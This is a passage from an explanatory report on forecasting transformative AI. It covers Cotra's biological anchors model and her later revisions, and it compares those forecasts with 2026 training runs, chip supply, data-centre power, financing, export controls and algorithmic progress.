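- **Hardware prices.** The cost of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- **Spending.** After a rapid rise up to 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Cotra based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

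At 2020 prices, training a system at the medium-horizon anchor would cost 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, about 3,500 times the world's annual output. If hardware prices halve twelve times by 2050, computation will be 4,096 times cheaper. If algorithms also improve by a factor of two every 2.5 years, the cost falls by another factor of 4,096, to about $18 billion. That would be affordable, since one percent of American GDP was already over $200 billion in 2020. Training at the long-horizon anchor would still cost about $6 trillion.

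Going by medians alone, a project could afford four anchors, with a combined weight of 60%, by 2050. Cotra's model gives a lower figure, 47%, because it uses the whole range of each anchor and counts only the part that a project could afford by that year. The same calculation gives about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. The model reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra put the chance by 2036 at roughly 15%.

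These are probabilities that the compute is affordable, and a project would still have to build the system. Cotra therefore thought the model somewhat too optimistic about early dates, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could interfere. She thought it too pessimistic about late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

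### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The change from her earlier forecast came more from a revised view of what the AI would need to do than from new data.

Ajeya Cotra had been picturing a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, first building AI developers that sped them up tenfold would cut the remaining time to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

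This lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had chosen long ones mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn hard new skills as quickly as people do, which would mean training it on many long learning tasks. By 2022 she had seen little sign that such training was starting to take less computing. But an AI that writes code for AI research might not need to learn new skills that quickly, since it would mostly do work similar to its training examples. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that developers could succeed with less computing, just by scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain. The horizon would then be about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 for her original short-horizon anchor.

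She also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates in her model, correcting this brings every date forward by about two and a half years. She now expected commercial success to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

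A few developments, however, suggested a later date. Companies had been slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into useful products, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

One reader objected that the new forecast implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training runs was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so the yearly chance would fall if the boom ended without transformative AI. The reader agreed that growth would slow at some point but doubted anyone could know it would happen around 2040. Cotra called her numbers volatile and suspected she was revising them too slowly because a large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable.

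### Her view in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts by the end of the year. She also predicted that the best model in December would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same success rate on 12-hour tasks, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

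METR investigated Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and found that its models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought the faster pace had lasted probably mainly because of AI's own contribution to the research. In her most recent statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a doubling of overall progress means AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by perhaps ten times. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional statement and not a new median, but it puts superintelligence more than twenty years earlier than her 2020 forecast put a less demanding milestone.

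### The anchors against the largest training runs

| Year | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

*AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites the New York Times for the GPT-1 figure. Our World in Data reported in December that the figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the highest in Epoch AI's database. The compute used in OpenAI's largest known training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

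Larger training runs may exist, since about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure, and none of the top seven comes from Anthropic. Many of the figures are also estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI may calculate one from the hardware used and how long it ran.

PaLM's training passed the simple lifetime estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2022, and GPT-6 Astra's used nearly a thousand times that much. PaLM was a capable language model but fell far short of a human adult's abilities, so the estimate was too low for the methods of the time.

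Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with a 2026 training run requires a conversion. At the rate of improvement she assumed, one FLOP in 2026 is worth about five in 2020, which makes GPT-6 Astra's training run equivalent to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, half the lifetime anchor. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, estimates that algorithms have improved much faster, by about threefold a year. Over six years, that is a gain of about 730 times, which makes the run equivalent to 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, well past the lifetime anchor and about 150 times short of the next one.

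The table starts from GPT-6 Astra and projects forward using both sets of growth rates. Cotra's three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, while the rate measured in the retrospective is 10.7 times a year.

| Anchor | Reached at Cotra's rates | Reached at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
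| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

The later dates in the right-hand column are doubtful because the calculation leaves out any limit on money, chips or electricity. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a training run about a million times larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

If the lifetime anchor is right, transformative AI should be arriving about now. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, though far more favourable than Cotra's 5% weight would suggest. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The speed-up at Anthropic is close to what Cotra had in mind in 2022 when she lowered the bar to automating AI research. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists running a business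 among the things AI still struggled with. The researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, only in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The lifetime anchor would be too low if a transformative model must do nearly all remote work, but it could be about right if a large acceleration of AI research is enough.

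Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and has not yet transformed the world. But this confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can finish, while Cotra's horizon length is how much experience the AI needs in training before it gets useful feedback. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about one subjective second, and they now complete tasks that take a person half a day. This is evidence for short horizons, but it is not decisive, because developers also train models on long tasks that give feedback only at the end, and nobody has published how much those tasks raise the average horizon. In any case, no known training run has reached 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, even after the conversion.

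The other four anchors remain untested. If transformative AI arrives in the next two or three years, all four estimates of the computing needed to train it will have been too high.

### Whether biology constrains AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of superintelligence, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount one needs is poor evidence about the amount the other needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, for example, and a steady rate of improvement doesn't describe that change well. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

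The Chinchilla result gives his first point some support. DeepMind had found that training a smaller model on more data could reach a given level of performance with less compute. Yet Cotra counted this as a reason for a later date, because she based the AI's size on the brain's, and training a model of fixed size on more data takes more compute. Several of her readers found this perverse, since developers can keep using the old method, so a better one should never delay them. The delay follows only if AI has to be as large as a brain, which Yudkowsky doubted.

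Yudkowsky's second point has held up less well so far. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The nearest thing to a new paradigm was letting models reason at length before answering, which developers began doing in 2024, and Astral Codex Ten considers that too small a change to count. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but progress with existing methods sped up before anyone had to replace them.

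The anchors affect the forecast less than either side supposed. Astral Codex Ten notes that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. Even a thousandfold error in that anchor shifts the date it gives by less than eight years at Cotra's growth rates, and by about three years at the measured rates.

Most of the error came from the growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who later extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research. That is higher than the 2.5 used above, probably because it covers the early years, when Cotra expected spending to rise fastest. The actual figure was 10.7, and most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had started from a study of image recognition in which the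 compute needed halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's biological anchors model the most informative forecast he knew of. He agreed with most of the specific complaints about it, and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended it only as a way to set limits on the date. He argued that training one giant model is an unusually wasteful way to build AI, so if even that becomes affordable by some year, a cleverer method should not take much longer.

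Cotra's model works fairly well as a limit on how late transformative AI could arrive, provided that compute keeps growing and that scaling up is enough. Cotra put the probability that scaling up is enough at about 80%. The model did badly as a limit on how early transformative AI could arrive. It put the probability of arrival by 2030 at only 8%, but 2030 became the median once Crox corrected the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out a few years earlier that Cotra gave wide ranges to the anchors but treated important growth rates as single fixed numbers, which made the forecast for the early years far too confident.

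Some later forecasters have replaced biological comparisons with measurements of AI performance. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's data on task length to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This method doesn't rely on brains or worms, but forecasters still have to decide how long a task the AI must be able to complete. The project's forecasters guessed between a few weeks and a few months for AI that could seriously speed up its own development.

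## How fast chips, data centres and power can grow

Training runs are getting bigger because a dollar buys more computing, companies are spending more, the leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's chips, and each run lasts longer. Forecasters usually extrapolate the total growth, but these trends can't all last equally long.

| Factor | Growth per year | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
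| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| Spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025 |
| One developer's share of the world's AI compute | 1.33× | 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4× | since about 2020 |

These factors multiply to about 4.7-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a similar 4.8-fold a year since 2020, though the match is partly luck because the periods differ. The first two factors increase the world's supply of compute by about 2.5-fold a year. The other two only give one training run more of that supply, and both are limited. A developer can't use more than all the world's chips, and a run much longer than a year makes little sense while better methods keep appearing.

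Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. A forecast that extends the 49% rate to 2030 therefore relies heavily on one change of chip generation. The longer-run growth rate is about 30% a year.

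### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip companies do not publish full sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with an H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates cover chips delivered, which may take months to install.

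The latest result, from Epoch AI's *AI chips* in October 2026, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that this further slowdown was not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

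Many articles still give a faster rate, 3.3-fold a year or a doubling every seven months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, got this rate in January 2026 by fitting one trend to quarterly sales since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The fit includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5-fold averages 3.3-fold a year, so both rates are consistent with the same past growth. Over the next four years, however, 3.3-fold growth would multiply compute by 119, and 2.5-fold growth by 39.

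Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to a total of about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year measured. At that pace, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute OpenAI had at the start of the year.

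Peak speed is an imperfect measure of what chips can do, because AI agents often wait for data to arrive from memory or other chips. Taking these delays into account, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. This figure is more useful for estimating how many copies of a finished system could work at once than how large a training run developers can afford.

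#### How much of it goes to one developer, and to one run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably somewhat over 1 million. Together they had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half. Most of the rest runs things such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services.

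OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's total and their share grows by a third each year, they will have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. From then on, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's factories allow.

A single training run could still take a larger part of a developer's compute. If each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and runs at 30% of it, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 6% of that. OpenAI could therefore make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, but it would have less compute for customers and experiments.

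#### The largest data centres

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Colossus 2, SpaceX | 1.1 million |
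| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | 2 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion, Meta | 3.7 million |

The plans date from June 2026, and by November Colossus 2 was the largest, as planned. The record grows only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, compared with 3.3-fold until now. Companies could still enlarge these sites or announce others. But the biggest data centres take up to two years to build, so most of those opening by early 2028 should already have been visible in mid-2026.

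The record for electrical power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing grows faster, which implies that computing per watt increases about 1.4-fold a year.

### What could stop the largest runs from growing

In 2024, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether that growth could last. It estimated four limits separately and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

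| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency is the delay from passing signals through a model's layers one after another, and extra chips can't remove it. The data limit includes images, video and audio as well as text, because the text on the public web would be enough for only about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The limit excludes AI-written text, which might raise it much further.

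Two years later, the forecast is almost exactly on course. GPT-6 Astra's training run was about 210 times smaller than the one forecast for 2030. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they will reach the forecast size in 3.9 years, in the summer of 2030. If they grow only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, they will reach it in the middle of 2032.

#### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: logic circuits that do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the logic and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

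Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four main American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That capacity was about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it reached 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The 2024 study had relied on TSMC's plans, which implied about 54,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC exceeded those plans by roughly a third, and packaging stopped being the tightest constraint.

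Memory became the main constraint on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. In early 2025, American chip designers could still expand by using memory that had been going to China, because new export controls had closed that market. By the second half of the year they were using almost the entire supply, so their output could then grow only as fast as memory production.

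Projections published in 2024 put growth in memory supply at 45 to 60% a year. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year with that supply, the number of operations per gigabyte would have to rise at least 1.5-fold each year, and chips have not followed that trend. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. For compute to keep growing at its current rate through 2027, memory production probably has to grow faster than projected, as packaging did. Spending on high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled in 2025, although higher prices accounted for part of the increase.

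AI has more room to grow in the production of logic chips. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, and their designers can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for the rest. But if AI's use of wafers doubled every year while total production rose by 20%, AI would need all of them by about 2029. After that, the industry would depend on new factories. A leading-edge factory takes four to five years from decision to full production, so one that a company commits to now would help from about 2031.

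The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million for one developer to have that many. At the present 2.6-fold growth, the world total passes 100 million in autumn 2027, so chip supply is about three years ahead of what the forecast required.

#### Electricity

The study expected power to run short before chips did. So far the order has been the reverse.

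Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold by January 2026 need over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double this to about 20 GW. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, so the American share is about 14 GW, or somewhat less because some chips were not yet installed. The study projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, reaching only 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. Even if a third of the chips were idle, companies found electricity considerably faster than utilities' plans suggested.

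If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. On that path, American AI demand passes 30 GW in 2027 and 100 GW in 2029. According to the study, going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort, since the whole country generated 477 GW on average in 2023. America added about 25 GW of gas capacity a year in the 2000s, but in 2029 it would have to add more than 50 GW within a year for AI alone. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but transmission lines take around ten, and the wait to connect a new plant to the grid averaged five.

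Cost is less of an obstacle than time. Buying a gas plant along with the chips would have added about 20% to the price of the hardware in 2024. The study projected that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the biggest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. A single campus might supply up to 5 GW, but developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

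#### Construction time

Bigger projects take longer to start. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days. Tens of thousands take about half a year to buy, a new data centre takes one to two years, and a large power station takes two to three. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, and at that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

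The first year of evidence goes against this argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI had given Meta's Hyperion as an example of a slow project, due in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer data show the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. The argument could still prove right for chip factories, which take longer to build.

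### Money

Worldwide capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure rose to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

Spending can't keep up with the growth of the largest training runs for long. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and developers already use most of the world's chips, so they can expand only by buying more. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, developers would have to multiply spending by 2.7 annually to quadruple compute every year. Spending would then reach about $20 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of what the world now produces. Even if it kept growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, it would reach almost $5 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that quadrupling compute every year is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy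 dramatically by 2030.

Companies are also changing how they pay for the chips. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, much of it in early 2026, when the company had only about $9 billion in yearly revenue.

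The largest piece was $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid after the rest in a default. Epoch AI judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion.

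AI shares then fell, with the PHLX index of chip companies losing a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

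Lower share prices do not cancel loans that investors have already committed, and most of the money for Anthropic's chips is due to be paid out by summer 2027. The next round of loans is more exposed to a fall in share prices. These loans are cheap because lenders trust Broadcom and Google to pay if a young AI company can't, and that trust depends partly on how the market values the AI business as a whole. If lending tightened in 2027, it would affect compute mostly in 2028 and 2029. The latest accounts showed no sign of this. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

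### Export controls and other policy

Governments influence who gets chips more than how many are made. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Chinese developers had been avoiding American export controls by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year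 or more if it loses this access altogether.

The rule probably matters little for forecasting when superintelligence will first exist anywhere. The best-equipped developers are American, and other customers will rent the chips that Chinese companies can't, as happened with the memory in 2025. The rule matters more for how far ahead the first developer would be. A policy that reduced the world's total compute, such as a treaty limiting it, would delay superintelligence, and so would local refusals to allow data centres if they became common enough.

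### Why the yearly chance of a breakthrough may peak before 2030

Almost everyone who has studied these limits expects compute growth to slow around 2030, though they disagree about exactly when. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that present trends can last until then, barring a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts an earlier slowdown, after growth of about 160-fold in the largest training systems between 2022 and 2026. The limits also arrive close together. On the figures above, American AI passes 100 GW and runs out of spare wafers in about 2029, and the leading developers use most of the world's chips by around 2030.

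A slowdown changes how a forecast spreads probability across years, because the chance of success in any year depends on how much developers increase training compute that year. Suppose nobody knows how much training compute is needed, and each further tenfold increase has a 10% chance of being the one that suffices.

| Growth in training compute | Tenfold steps covered per year | Chance of success that year |
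|---|---|---|
| 4.8× (every factor growing) | 0.68 | 7% |
| 2.5× (only supply growing) | 0.40 | 4% |
| 1.5× (spending flat, chips improving) | 0.18 | 2% |

If the fast rate lasts through 2030, the middle rate through 2034 and the slow rate after that, the most likely arrival years are 2027 to 2030, but the cumulative probability is only 27% by the end of 2030 and reaches 50% in 2038. So a forecaster can consistently think that each of the next four years is more likely than any later year and still give a median in the late 2030s. Cotra's 2022 forecast had the same shape, for the same reason.

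The 10% is made up, and the peak depends on spreading it evenly. Someone who is fairly sure that superintelligence requires a million times the compute of today's training runs should expect the yearly chance to peak later, whatever happens to growth. Better algorithms can also bring progress without new chips, but researchers need compute to find and test them, so a chip shortage would probably slow that progress too.

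A more basic objection is that the forecast of slower growth after 2030 depends on ordinary economic limits, such as how much of the world's output investors will put into data centres. AI that could do most work would raise those limits by making the world richer and by building things faster. The forecast therefore applies only if AI has not become transformative by 2030.

### A forecast with the slowdown built in

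In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measured those abilities using METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

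In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve according to how much compute developers spend on experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If both kinds of compute grow steadily, so do algorithms, and the result is a simple proportion:

**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)**

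Growth rates here are logarithmic, so when compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling each year, its growth rate halves. The time horizon then doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

Two quantities that both grew exponentially over the same six years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on trends over time. They examined two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at nearly the same slope in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive.

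For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press in 2025, which slow down from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are much longer, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks. This is a problem for forecasts that date superintelligence by extending METR's trend, since superintelligence would lie well beyond month-long tasks.

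The model assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so AI researchers cannot speed up that search by their own work. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But millions of AI researchers would make a larger difference, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that the assumption was already failing in 2026.

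AI has also started from a higher point than it does in the model. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months from there, it would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in the spring of 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections has had much time to take effect.

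## How better software changes the hardware needed

The compute needed for a given result keeps falling as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. Over the last decade, this algorithmic progress has probably contributed almost as much to the largest AI models as the growth in hardware. A forecast based on chips alone therefore gives too late a date, though the correction is smaller if the software gains themselves depend on chips.

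### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers choose a level of performance and work out how much training compute each year's methods need to reach it. One early target was the performance of the image-recognition network AlexNet. Cotra started from an estimate that the compute needed halves every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Genewein and colleagues, who also draw on later work, estimate an improvement of about threefold each year.

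Language models are often compared by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three more estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Another group measured how fast the price of using openly available models had fallen, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about threefold. The highest of the main published figures, about sixfold a year, comes from a 2025 study that compared models across many benchmarks.

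### Effective compute, worked through

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting year. Genewein and colleagues got their tenfold yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down from 11.25.

Suppose a system would need 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with today's methods, and the largest training run today uses 10<sup>27</sup>. If compute grows fourfold a year, closing the gap takes five years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the wait falls to 2.8 years. By then the largest run would have grown 47-fold, to about 4.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and better methods would have cut the requirement 21-fold, to the same amount.

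| Yearly growth in physical compute | Wait with no algorithmic progress | Wait with 3× a year | Wait with 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 5 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.5× | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5× | 17 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| None | Never | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Algorithmic progress shortens the wait most when compute grows slowly. If spending levels off and compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, threefold annual algorithmic progress cuts a 17-year wait to less than five years. Anyone who expects a hardware slowdown around 2030 to delay superintelligence by a decade or more therefore needs a reason to expect software progress to slow too.

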